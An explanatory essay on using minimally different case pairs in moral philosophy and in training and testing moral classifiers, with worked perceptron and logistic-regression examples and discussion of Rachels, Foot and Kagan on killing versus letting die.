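# Contrast cases in moral learning: using minimally different pairs to revise a classifier

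## What a contrast case is

A contrast case matches another case in every feature except one. Suppose Jill kills Jack in self-defence in one case, and kills him in the same way but not in self-defence in another. Most people would call the first killing permissible and the second impermissible. Because the two descriptions otherwise match, self-defence seems to explain the difference. Philosophers use such pairs to argue about what makes an act wrong. Machine learning researchers use them to check, and sometimes correct, programs that classify acts as permissible or impermissible.

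A *case* is a description of an act, with its circumstances, motives and consequences, for a person or program to judge. Its *verdict* is a moral label, here permissible or impermissible. A *morally relevant feature* is one that counts for or against a verdict. Jill's acting in self-defence is morally relevant, unlike the day of the week. (Strictly, "in self-defence" combines Jack's attack and Jill's reason for killing him, but it can count as one feature for now.) Two cases that differ in only one feature form a *contrast pair*, and each is the other's contrast case.

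Jill's two killings deserve different verdicts, so they are a *diverging pair*. In a *matching pair*, the two cases deserve the same verdict. For example, Jill killing Jack in self-defence and Jack killing Jill in self-defence are a matching pair, because it should not matter which of them is the attacker. If a judge gives both of Jill's killings the same verdict, the judge has got one of them wrong, and they are still a diverging pair because the definition depends on the verdicts they deserve.

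Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, use the same device and call it a "minimal pair". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), such as a pair about comforting or mocking a crying child. They had already used other pairs to locate the internal components that change a model's moral answers, and they used these pairs to test whether those components respond specifically to moral content or to all judgments of conduct.

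### How a classifier learns from cases

A *classifier* is a program that learns from cases people have already labelled with verdicts, and returns a verdict when given a case. The philosopher Marcello Guarini gives examples of labelled cases in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013). In one, Jill kills Jack to make money, and the verdict is "impermissible". In another, Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, many innocent lives are saved, and the verdict is "permissible".

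In the simplest design, the program represents each feature as 1 if the case has it and 0 if it does not. It keeps a weight for every feature and adds up the weights of the features that are present. It classifies the case as permissible if the sum is above zero and impermissible if the sum is below zero. To train on a labelled case, the program compares the sum with a target (1 for permissible, −1 for impermissible) and moves the weights of the features present a small step in the direction that brings the sum closer to the target.

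In the example of Jill's two killings, both weights start at zero. The killing without self-defence has the target −1, so the weight on killing goes down. The killing in self-defence has the target 1, so the weights on killing and on self-defence both go up. After many passes through the pair, the weights settle at −1 for killing and 2 for self-defence. The sums are then −1 for the killing without self-defence and 2 − 1 = 1 for the killing in self-defence, which match the targets without anyone having written a rule for either case. A neural network learns by the same kind of correction, but it passes the numbers through intermediate layers, so one feature can alter the influence of another.

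Researchers usually test a classifier on cases that were not in its training data and measure the share it gets right. That share can be very high even when the classifier lacks a distinction altogether. If ten of 1,000 test cases are killings in self-defence, a classifier that condemns every killing and makes no other mistakes scores 99%.

A classifier can also miss a distinction when two features always occur together in its training cases. Guarini's permissible killing above is done in self-defence and also saves many lives. If every permissible killing in the training cases were like that, the program could put the whole weight of 2 on the lives saved and none on self-defence. It would still fit all its training cases and every test case drawn from the same source, but it would classify Jill's killing as impermissible if she were defending only herself.

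Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call such regularities systematic gaps and point out that a test set from the same source as the training set has the same gaps. For example, in one dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" hardly ever occur in pairs where it does, so a program can do well by checking for those words. To address this, they edited test items from ten datasets by hand, making small changes that typically alter the correct label. Performance was lower on the edited items, in some cases by as much as 25%.

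Moral classifiers have failed in the same way. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) edited items from Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives about moral and immoral conduct. Edits of three to five words that changed the correct label reduced accuracy from 99.8% to as low as 51%, close to chance for two equally common labels.

Language models can give nearly the same moral rating to two similarly worded scenarios that people judge very differently. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had 374 people and four models rate 30 scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). On the original wordings, the models' average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.97 or above. The researchers then reworded each scenario slightly. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard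 to shame him, and the new version replaces "shame" with "shave". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while that of GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models, only rose from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the reworded scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

The four models are old, so these figures don't show what current systems can do. Not all the rewordings are strict contrast pairs either. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten, which changes more than one feature. But the beard scenario is a strict contrast pair, and a correlation of 0.99 on the original items gave no sign that GPT-4o-mini would miss it.

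### Contributory and total standards

Even if a judge, human or otherwise, reaches the right verdict on both of Jill's killings, we can ask what general principle, if any, the verdicts reflect. In a companion article in *Topoi*, Guarini distinguishes two ways of reading a principle such as "killing is wrong".

On the first reading, the principle that all killing is impermissible is a *total standard*, meaning that it has no exceptions. If Jill killed Jack, it follows that what she did is impermissible, and no further fact, including self-defence, changes that conclusion. Both killings are therefore impermissible on this reading, so anyone who accepts the two verdicts has to give up the principle or amend it.

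The obvious amendment, "killing is impermissible except in self-defence", is again a total standard, and it fits the pair. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that some people overreact in defending themselves, so the exception needs an exception, and perhaps that one needs another.

On the second reading, "killing is wrong" is a *contributory standard*, which means that killing counts towards impermissibility but other features may outweigh it. Suppose killing counts against an act by an amount *k* and self-defence counts in its favour by an amount *s*. The plain killing comes to −*k* and is impermissible. The killing in self-defence comes to *s* − *k* and is permissible if *s* is greater than *k*. The principle fits both verdicts without an exception clause, because killing still counts against the act when Jill kills to save her own life.

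The simple classifier above, with weights of −1 and 2, behaves as though it followed strict contributory standards, under which a feature contributes the same amount in every case. Guarini uses a weaker kind, which fixes only whether a feature counts for or against an act and lets the amount vary. For example, a killing may count more heavily against an act if it was planned in advance.

Contributory standards list what counts for and against an act but leave the judge to work out the balance, a drawback that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* makes clear. The entry also reports a serious objection to total standards. If one total standard makes an act wrong and another makes the same act right, one of them is false. A morality made up of several total standards therefore cannot allow for an act with real reasons both for and against it, and killing an attacker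 seems to be such an act.

### Generalists and particularists

Philosophers disagree about how much morality depends on principles of either kind. *Generalists* hold that morality is best understood in terms of moral principles, and *particularists* deny this. As Guarini (2011) observes in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics*, this is a second-order dispute about how to understand and engage in ethical reasoning, so a generalist and a particularist may well agree about both of Jill's killings.

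The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) places W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930, on both sides because he accepted principles about what counts for or against an act but did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what one ought to do overall. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist of recent decades, rejects both kinds of principle. He bases this on holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts one way in one case may count the other way, or not at all, in another.

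Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against Dancy from the way people learn the word "right". Nobody can encounter every possible right act, yet people learn to apply the word to new ones. The three conclude that learners must have recognized something that right acts have in common, and that a statement of it would be a moral principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy replies that people learn many words from typical examples. Competent speakers count penguins as birds, for instance, because penguins have enough of the typical properties of birds, even though they don't fly. Dancy has also suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without any moral rules.

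The reply about birds works better against total standards than against contributory ones. If flying and having feathers each count towards being a bird, and other properties can make up for a lack of one, then the typical properties behave very much like contributory standards. Guarini similarly argues that a network's trained weights may contain implicit contributory standards, even though nobody gives the network a moral principle. A holist can answer that a typical property might count differently alongside unusual ones, and a pair of cases about Jill and Jack will not settle whether it does.

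If moral distinctions can be learned from cases alone, a person or a program could learn the distinction between Jill's two killings from examples and verdicts before anyone had put it into words. If they cannot, someone will also have to give a classifier principles, however many labelled cases it receives.

### Analogies, dilemmas and counterfactual explanations

An argument from analogy also compares two cases, but its purpose is to show that they deserve the same verdict despite their differences. Judith Thomson's argument about abortion is a famous example. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argues that if you may disconnect yourself, then a woman may end a pregnancy that results from rape, because in both cases somebody has used force to make one life depend on another. The two cases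 differ in dozens of ways, and the argument works only if none of these differences matter.

Some of Thomson's critics think it matters that disconnecting the violinist lets him die, whereas abortion kills. This objection can be turned into a contrast pair. A person lets another die in the first case and kills another in the second, and in both cases is freed from an imposed burden as a result. Guarini trained his network to classify the first as permissible and the second as impermissible, without taking a side on abortion. Anyone who thinks the two cases deserve the same verdict will regard them as a matching pair.

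A dilemma is a single case with two options under the same circumstances. For example, Jack attacks Jill, and she must choose between killing him and dying. The contrast pair has two cases, in which Jill does the same thing under different circumstances. Writing out the dilemma's two options as separate cases would not produce a contrast pair, because the cases would differ in what Jill does, who dies and who is responsible for the death.

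Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to mistake for contrast cases, because they too involve a small edit. A counterfactual explanation of a program's output is a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose that a classifier labels it permissible for Jill to kill Jack in self-defence but impermissible for Jack to kill Jill in self-defence. Swapping the names changes the output, so the swap helps to explain the output, although the correct verdict is the same in both cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, mentions that an early network of Guarini's could develop a similar bias, favouring one sex, if the training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things.

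Whether two cases form a diverging pair depends on the verdicts they deserve, not on any program's output. Gardner and colleagues similarly distinguish their edited test items from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered so that a program changes its decision while the correct label stays the same. They also advise against consulting a program while writing the edits, since the items would then reflect that one program's weaknesses.

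### Three uses of a pair

People can use a contrast pair to discover that a feature matters. Somebody who has only thought about killing in general may find, by comparing Jill's two killings, that self-defence affects the verdict. At this stage, the verdicts are the evidence that the feature is relevant.

A pair can also test a classifier. People must first settle the verdict for each case, and the classifier passes only if it returns both. Giving credit for single cases would be misleading, because a classifier that labels every killing wrong would get one of the two cases in Jill's pair right, and so would one that labels every killing permissible.

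Trainers can also use contrast cases to revise a classifier that has failed the test. They add the two cases to the training set with the correct verdicts, retrain the classifier, and check whether it now distinguishes them. In 2005, Guarini discussed this "contrast case method" as a way to test and revise neural networks' classifications of moral cases.

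## Why a pair with different verdicts is informative

Anyone who thinks that Jill may kill Jack in self-defence, but may not kill him in the same way otherwise, has to accept that self-defence matters. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two cases that differ in no morally relevant respect deserve the same verdict.
2. Jill's two killings deserve different verdicts.
3. The two killings differ in one feature only, self-defence.
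4. Therefore, self-defence is morally relevant in these cases.

The argument is valid. The killings differ only in whether they were in self-defence, so if that were irrelevant, they would deserve the same verdict. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes the use of contrast cases in ethics in much the same terms.

John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule for finding causes, has the same form. In an example from *Mill's Methods of Induction*, a smith heats and hammers two similar pieces of iron in the same way but dips only one into water after the final heating. If that piece turns out harder, the dipping made the difference. Mill concludes only that the circumstance that differs is the effect, the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause. In a moral pair we can rule out the first possibility, because a verdict does not bring about the facts of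 the case. But self-defence may well be only part of what makes Jill's killing permissible. Perhaps it also matters that she couldn't escape, which is true in both cases.

The smith can only hope that the two pieces of iron didn't differ in any other way, whereas someone writing a moral pair can stipulate that everything else is the same. But the writer has no instrument for determining the verdicts, as the smith does for measuring hardness.

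### Testing the premises

The claim that like cases deserve like verdicts is hard to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second theft matched the first in its amount, its method, the breach of trust, the later spending and every consequence, it seems that the second could not be right. Philosophers use the term *supervenience* for the principle that two acts cannot differ ethically without differing in some other way. Vayrynen (2016), in a chapter for *The Routledge Handbook of Metaethics*, finds such claims "immensely plausible", including the claim about permissibility. According to *Naturalism and Normativity*, even Dancy believes in moral supervenience, so a particularist who rejects every moral principle can still accept this premise.

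Philosophers disagree about what kind of difference must accompany an ethical difference. Most say it must be a natural one, but if supernatural beings are possible, two situations with the same natural facts might differ ethically because of how those beings treat each other. If any property counts, including ethical ones, the requirement is trivial, because an ethical difference satisfies it by itself. A contrast pair can be trivial in the same way. "Jill justifiably kills Jack" and "Jill unjustifiably kills Jack" differ in one word and deserve different verdicts, but nobody learns from them when killing is justified. Whoever writes a pair therefore has to describe the differing feature without presupposing the verdict.

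The argument also works without moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Klagge's version of supervenience, which is about judges. On this version, it is a mistake to treat two circumstances as ethically different while believing they are identical in all other respects. A judge who permits one of Jill's killings and condemns the other must either treat self-defence as relevant or withdraw one of the verdicts. This version is enough for training a classifier, because the labels are somebody's verdicts.

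Consistency is an easy standard to meet, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism points out that people who condemn lies to friends but not lies to strangers can be consistent if their principle is "don't lie to your friends". Their verdicts on a pair of such lies imply that friendship is relevant to whether one may lie. Someone who finds this conclusion absurd can instead infer that one of the verdicts is wrong. This is the natural response when the only difference between two cases is that Jack and Jill have swapped names. Which conclusion we draw depends on whether we doubt the verdicts more than the relevance of the feature that differs.

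The two cases in a pair rarely differ in exactly one feature. If Jill kills in self-defence, then Jack attacked her, she was probably afraid, and he may have been holding a knife. The same problem arises for pairs that compare killing with letting die. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, suggests two ways to relax the requirement. Either the cases must be as similar as possible given that one is a killing and the other is not, or they may also differ in ways that result from that difference. Under either definition, the pair shows only that self-defence *or something that comes with it* is relevant. If we suspect that Jill's fear excuses her, we need another pair in which she is equally afraid in both cases.

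The conclusion also supports only a weak reading of "relevant." Supervenience means that verdicts vary only when other things vary, but it doesn't explain why. Suppose Jack is drowning and Jill walks past. In one case she can swim and could easily save him, and in the other she can't swim and has no way to help. Walking past deserves condemnation only in the first case, so her ability to swim makes a difference. But it would be odd to say that being able to swim counts against walking past. The danger to Jack counts against it, and Jill's ability to swim allows that danger to be a reason for her to act. Dancy calls features like her ability to swim *enablers*. A pair with different verdicts shows that a feature makes a difference, but not whether it does so as a reason or as an enabler.

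### Why a matching pair proves less

If a change of verdict proves that a feature matters, it is tempting to think that an unchanged verdict proves that it doesn't. Suppose that Jill, who is drunk, takes Jack's car without asking and drives it home. If she had been sober, it would still have been impermissible to take the car. It doesn't follow that drunkenness is irrelevant to whether one may drive, as the other combinations show:

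| | Jill is sober | Jill is drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Jack lent her the car | permissible | impermissible |
| Jack did not lend her the car | impermissible | impermissible |

The two cases in the bottom row are a matching pair, because the theft is enough to make both of them wrong. The top row has no theft, so the same change in Jill produces a diverging pair. Keeling calls cases *disjunctive* when, as here, either of two factors is sufficient for a verdict. Mill's methods face the same difficulty, because removing one of two sufficient causes leaves the effect in place. Mill admits in *A System of Logic* that he had explained the methods on the simplifying assumption that each effect has only one cause.

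A classifier that adds up weights can represent these verdicts. Let every case start with a constant of 1, and let drunkenness and theft each have a weight of −2. The sum is 1 when neither is present, −1 when one is, and −3 when both are. Drunkenness lowers the sum by 2 in both rows, but in the bottom row the sum is already below zero without it, so the verdict doesn't change.

Keeling's *additive model* of reasons has no constant, which limits the verdicts it can give. On this model, one ought to do something just in case the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, and each factor has the value 1 if present and −1 if absent. When only one of two factors is present, the sum is either *w*₁ − *w*₂ or *w*₂ − *w*₁. These are opposites, so they can give the same verdict only if both are zero. If a sum of zero counts as "ought", the model can handle cases where either factor is enough but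 not cases where both are necessary. If it counts as "ought not", the reverse is true. Adding a constant shifts both sums together and removes this restriction on a classifier, although Keeling argues that no plausible modification saves the additive model as an account of reasons.

The best-known matching pair in moral philosophy comes from James Rachels, and *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) uses it to introduce "the contrast strategy". Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels invites us to agree that Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

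In *The additive fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan objects that Rachels needs an extra assumption, namely that a relevant factor makes a difference in *every* pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Without this assumption, killing may be no worse than letting die for Smith and Jones and yet be worse elsewhere. With it, a single pair in which killing seemed worse would show that killing is worse than letting die, while Smith and Jones would show that it is no worse. Anyone who accepts the verdicts that Guarini gave his network has such a pair in the cases from the abortion debate, in which a person escapes an imposed burden either by letting someone die or by killing.

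The objection is even stronger when the only verdicts are permissible and impermissible. Kagan traces Rachels's assumption to the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. Even if that idea is correct, a relevant feature must change the sum but need not move it across zero, as the drunken theft illustrates.

Some pairs with matching verdicts also differ in degree. In one of Hill's examples, Jones is about to kill his cousin with a gentle but deadly gas when he notices that an unconnected leak will kill the boy anyway. In one version, he stands by while the leak kills the boy. In the other, he patches the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill thinks both acts are bad but the killing is at least a bit worse. A classifier with two labels would have to label both impermissible, and its training data would not record the difference Hill sees.

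Hill also argues that a pair may seem to match even when its cases don't. Kopeikin, a philosopher who defends Rachels's conclusion, wrote a pair in which a coin toss determines who kills and who lets die. According to Hill, drawing attention to luck makes different acts seem alike. He compares two equally drunk drivers who hit the same kerb, only one of whom finds a family on the pavement. Once we notice that luck alone separates them, their acts seem equivalent. On his view, the coin toss would make killing and letting die seem equivalent even if killing were worse, so our intuition about the pair is not evidence for either position. Hill's claim about luck is open to dispute, and he acknowledges that some readers do not share the intuition about the drivers. But his general point applies to any matching pair. Equal verdicts are evidence that a feature is irrelevant only if the verdicts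 would probably have differed had it been relevant.

### Counting the information in a verdict

Under some assumptions, we can calculate exactly how informative a well-chosen pair is. Suppose ten conditions might bear on whether Jill may drive Jack's car: Jack agreed, she is sober, she has a licence, the brakes work, the car is red, and so on. She may drive it if and only if all the conditions in some subset of the ten hold, but the learner does not know which subset. Each condition is either in the subset or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules.

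The case in which all ten conditions hold is permissible under every one of these rules. If removing one condition makes the act impermissible, the correct rule requires that condition, and otherwise it does not. Either verdict eliminates half of the 1,024 rules and leaves 512. Restoring that condition and testing another in the same way leaves 256, and after ten verdicts only one rule remains. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because nine verdicts with two possible values each can distinguish at most 512 rules.

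A pair with the same verdict can prove that a feature isn't required if the starting case meets every condition of the rule. Suppose Jill may drive her car when it is red. If she may still drive it when it is blue, the rule doesn't require it to be red, since no other unmet condition could have determined the verdict. But if Jill starts out drunk and without a licence, sobering her up might leave the verdict unchanged because she still has no licence, even though the rule requires her to be sober.

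Randomly drawn cases are much less informative. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each condition holds, and in the resulting case five hold and five do not. Only 32 of the 1,024 rules make this case permissible, namely those that require nothing beyond the five conditions that hold. The most likely verdict is therefore "impermissible", which eliminates only those 32 rules and leaves 992. The learner finds out that at least one necessary condition is missing, but it could be any of the five that do not hold.

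A learner needs many more verdicts when cases are drawn at random. If the true rule requires five of the ten conditions, only one random case in 32 is permissible. To learn that the other five are unnecessary, the learner has to see each of them missing from some permissible case. On average this takes nearly four permissible cases, and so more than 120 random ones, compared with the ten verdicts above. Two random cases also rarely form a contrast pair, since they differ in exactly one condition only about 1% of the time.

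All these figures depend on the assumption that the rule is a list of necessary conditions. If the rule could assign any verdicts to the 1,024 combinations, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and ten verdicts would leave the other 1,014 cases open. Ten pairs are so informative only because the learner already knows what kind of rule to look for.

### Winston's near misses

For his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), Patrick Winston built a program that learned in a similar way. It learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks, most famously the concept of an arch. It described each scene by the objects in it and the relations between them, such as one block supporting another.

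*A Blocks World Learning Example* divides the procedure into three steps. The program takes the description of one known arch as its first definition. It compares the definition with other arches and loosens it to include them. Finally, it compares the definition with *near misses*, which are scenes that just fail to be arches, and tightens it to exclude them.

For example, the first arch might be two upright blocks standing apart with a third block across them. The teacher then pushes the uprights together until they touch and tells the program this is no longer an arch. Since nothing else has changed, the program adds to its definition that the uprights must not touch. If the teacher puts the top block on the ground and says the result is not an arch, the program learns that the uprights must support it. If the teacher replaces the top block with a wedge and says the result is still an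 arch, the program drops the requirement that the top piece be a block.

Winston allowed only near misses as negative examples because an ordinary negative example has too many possible explanations. If the uprights touched and the top block also lay on the ground, the program could not determine which of the two kept the scene from being an arch. A near miss differs from the program's current definition in one respect, so there is only one thing to correct. It is slightly different from a contrast case, which differs in one respect from another case. A scene could match an earlier arch in all but one respect and still differ from the program's definition in several, if the program had learned a wrong definition from earlier scenes.

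The program learns about the wedge from a matching pair, and this inference is safe for the same reason as the one about the blue car. The program assumes that an arch is whatever meets all the conditions in its definition, and the first arch meets all of them.

Murdock (1997), summarizing the version Winston published in 1975, says its main lesson is that a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples is enough for effective learning. Choosing those examples is much of the work. Winston's teacher knew what an arch was and which details the program might get wrong. Someone using near misses to teach a program about killing must likewise either suspect beforehand that self-defence matters or go through a list of candidate features one by one.

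### What a pair does to a linear classifier

Winston's program wrote its corrections into an explicit definition. A classifier that adds up weights has no definition to correct, but a contrast pair can still direct the change to the right weights. This is easiest to see with the *perceptron*, one of the oldest training rules, which changes the weights only when the classifier makes a mistake. The rule adds a case's features to the weights if the case is permissible and subtracts them if it is impermissible. When a permissible case *a* and an impermissible case *b* each cause one correction, the total change is *a* − *b*, so the features they share cancel out and only their differences remain.

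Suppose a classifier has three features: a constant (1 in every case), killing, and self-defence. Its weights start at (0, −1, 0), so it initially classifies every killing as wrong. Jill's killing in self-defence is *a* = (1, 1, 1), and her other killing is *b* = (1, 1, 0). A case's score is the sum of the weights of its features, as before, and a score of zero counts as a mistake.

| Case | Score | Correction | New weights |
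|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (permissible) | −1 | add *a* | (1, 0, 1) |
| *b* (impermissible) | 1 | subtract *b* | (0, −1, 1) |
| *a* (permissible) | 0 | add *a* | (1, 0, 2) |
| *b* (impermissible) | 1 | subtract *b* | (0, −1, 2) |

The scores are now 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, both correct, so training stops. The weight on self-defence has risen from 0 to 2, while the constant and the weight on killing have returned to their starting values. After the first correction the weights were (1, 0, 1), so the classifier would briefly have permitted every killing.

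The cancellation is exact only if both cases cause the same number of corrections. If all the weights start at zero, so that the classifier does not yet favor either verdict on killing, the same procedure takes three corrections on *a* and four on *b*, and ends at (−1, −1, 3). The shared weights change this time because the classifier still had to learn that the plain killing is wrong.

Now suppose that the cases differ in two ways, because Jill's killing in self-defence also saves many lives. With lives saved as a fourth feature, *a* is (1, 1, 1, 1) and *b* is (1, 1, 0, 0). Starting from (0, −1, 0, 0), one correction on each case gives (0, −1, 1, 1), and the classifier gets both cases right. But it has given self-defence and lives saved equal weight. If Jill defends only herself, the score is −1 + 1 = 0, which is no verdict. The program stops learning from the pair because it makes no more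 mistakes on it. A contrast case with self-defence but no lives saved would show the error.

*Logistic regression*, a common alternative to the perceptron, adjusts the weights after every case, including those that the classifier gets right. It converts the score into a probability *p* that the case is permissible, using the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For a permissible case, it changes the weight of each feature present in proportion to 1 − *p*, and for an impermissible case in proportion to −*p*. If the program processes both cases together, the weight of a shared feature therefore changes in proportion to

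(1 − *p*(*a*)) − *p*(*b*) = 1 − *p*(*a*) − *p*(*b*),

whereas the weight on self-defence, which is present only in *a*, changes in proportion to 1 − *p*(*a*).

The updates to the shared weights cancel exactly when the two probabilities add up to 1, for instance at 0.9 and 0.1. If a classifier labels every killing impermissible, the sum starts below 1. With weights of (0, −1, 0), for example, both of Jill's killings have a score of −1 and a probability of about 0.27. A step of size 1 raises the weight on self-defence by 0.73, but it also raises the constant and the weight on killing by 0.46 each. The probability that the plain killing is permissible then rises from 0.27 to 0.48, even though its training label is "impermissible". A trainer who stopped here would have a classifier that barely classifies plain killing as impermissible. The two probabilities now add up to 1.14, so the next step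 lowers the shared weights again.

In a deep network, which has intermediate layers, the corrections are even less certain to cancel. Suppose one intermediate unit is active only when killing and self-defence are both present. In the most common design, an inactive unit outputs zero, and a case that leaves it inactive does not change the weights leading into it. Jill's killing in self-defence then changes the weight from killing to this unit, but her other killing does not, so nothing cancels the change. In a language model, the numbers that represent a word depend on its context. Two descriptions of Jill's act may both contain the word "killed", but the model can represent the word differently in each, and the corrections will then differ too. The model also uses the same weights to process sentences that have nothing to do with killing, so trainers have to test a retrained model to find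 out what else has changed.

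## How far the lesson of one pair carries

The two cases in which Jill kills Jack show that self-defence matters there, but they don't establish that it matters in every killing, or always by the same amount. Philosophers have debated such inferences mostly by comparing killing with letting die. One famous pair of cases seems to show that the difference between them is irrelevant, and another seems to show that it can determine whether an act is permissible.

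### Two drowned cousins

In 1973 the American Medical Association endorsed the doctrine that doctors may sometimes withhold treatment and let a dying patient die, but may never take direct action to kill one. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, objects that this can be cruel. He describes a patient with incurable throat cancer who will die within days, is in terrible pain, and asks the doctor to end it. Withholding treatment may prolong the pain, while a lethal injection would stop it. The doctrine makes sense only if killing is worse than letting die, and Rachels uses the story of Smith and Jones to argue that it isn't.

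Smith, who drowns his six-year-old cousin, and Jones, who lets his drown, are as alike as Rachels can make them. Each stands to inherit if the boy dies, and Jones waits "ready to push the child's head back under" if necessary. The argument runs as follows:

1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Jones behaves no better than Smith.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would behave better than Smith.
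4. Therefore, killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

To support the second premise, Rachels imagines Jones pleading that he only stood there and watched. If letting die were less bad than killing, this plea should excuse him at least a little, and Rachels thinks it doesn't excuse him at all. He argues that people believe killing is worse because most of the killings they hear about are murders, while most of the cases of letting die involve humane doctors. They then attribute the badness of the murderer's motive to the act of killing.

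He then applies the conclusion to medicine. He admits that doctors do not act for personal gain and that their patients are not healthy children, but he insists that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for those reasons. This extends the lesson a long way, because the cousins differ from the patient in whether they consent, in whether death is a loss to them, and in the motives of the person responsible.

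### Two rescues

Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1984) contains a diverging pair. In Rescue I, we are driving to save five people from the incoming tide when we hear of one person in danger elsewhere. If we turn aside to help him, the five will drown. In Rescue II, a man lies trapped on a narrow, rocky road, and we can reach the five only by driving over him. He is in no danger except from us. In both stories, one person dies if we go on and five die if we don't. Foot thinks it is clear that we may leave the man to die in Rescue I but may not drive over him in Rescue II.

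Philosophers who side with Rachels usually say that some other difference, such as motive or burden, explains verdicts like these. That explanation is hard to defend here, because the motive, the number of deaths and the burden of stopping are the same in both rescues.

Foot distinguishes between starting a sequence of events that leads to a death and allowing one we did not start to continue. She does not rely on the word "kill" to mark this distinction, because turning off a respirator might count as killing the patient, yet it seems morally no different from letting the patient die. The distinction matters, she argues, because people have a right against interference and sometimes also a right to help, and it typically takes more to override the right against interference. Saving five people justifies withholding help from the man in Rescue I, but not running over the man in Rescue II.

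On the same account, Foot can accept what Rachels says about Smith and Jones. Jones had a duty to help, both out of charity and because adults owe children special care, and nothing overrode it. Smith had a duty not to interfere. Each man violated a duty, and the violations may well be equally bad. In Rescue I, however, the five lives override the duty to help, so leaving the man violates no duty.

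Foot concludes only that the distinction sometimes determines what we may do, and she says she never claimed it always does. Her pair is enough for that conclusion if we accept her verdicts on the two cases. Rachels needs his pair to show that the difference never matters in itself, which is a claim about every context, including the ones he didn't describe.

### The additive fallacy

Foot anticipates the question of how a consideration can count against an act in one case without counting against it in every case. Kagan answers that people find this puzzling because they picture moral reasoning as addition. On that picture, each feature contributes a fixed amount to the status of an act, whatever the other features are. If killing contributes −4, then replacing letting die with killing must lower the total by 4 in every pair. A single pair in which the total stays the same would therefore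 prove that killing contributes nothing in any case.

The third premise about Smith and Jones depends on this assumption, and Kagan calls relying on it the additive fallacy. He objects that a different pair would prove the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also asks why the features should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way.

A small example shows how much depends on this. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on doing and allowing harm, describes a choice that Maria faces between her own life and Wilfred's. It seems permissible for her to save herself rather than him, but impermissible to save herself by running him over. Now put Jill and Jack in similar situations, and add cases in which Jack is trying to kill her. Let *k* be 1 if Jill kills Jack and 0 if she lets him die, and let *d* be 1 if Jack is an attacker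 and 0 if he is innocent. An act is permissible if its score is above zero. Two possible rules are:

Rule A: score = 1 − 4*k*

Rule B: score = 1 − 4*k*(1 − *d*)

Under Rule A, killing always lowers the score by 4. Under Rule B, it lowers the score by 4 if Jack is innocent and not at all if he is an attacker.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Jill lets an innocent Jack die | 1, permissible | 1, permissible |
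| Jill kills an innocent Jack | −3, impermissible | −3, impermissible |
| Jill lets an attacking Jack die | 1, permissible | 1, permissible |
| Jill kills an attacking Jack | −3, impermissible | 1, permissible |

The top two rows are a diverging pair with the same scores under both rules, so we can't use them to decide which rule is correct. If we conclude from this pair that killing always counts against an act, we have picked Rule A over Rule B without evidence. A philosopher who thought only about attackers and accepted Rule B's verdicts would see the bottom two rows as a matching pair, and might make the opposite mistake of concluding that killing is never worse than letting die.

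The verdict on killing an attacker separates the rules. Anyone who permits it has to reject Rule A.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that Kagan blames the wrong thing. His example, which comes from Kant, concerns the value of situations rather than the permissibility of acts. If a person is virtuous, it is better that she is happy, but if she is vicious, it is better that she is unhappy. We can give the four combinations values that fit this view:

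| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 3 | 1 |
| Vicious | −1 | 0 |

Happiness adds 2 in the top row and subtracts 1 in the bottom row, so it has no fixed value. But Brown shows that the totals can still be sums if we divide the situations into different parts, which are claims containing "or". Let "virtuous or happy" be worth 1, "virtuous or unhappy" 2, "vicious or happy" 0, and "vicious or unhappy" −2. Exactly three of these claims are true of any person. For someone virtuous and happy, they are the first three, and 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. For someone vicious and happy, the true claims add up to 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The other two totals also come out right.

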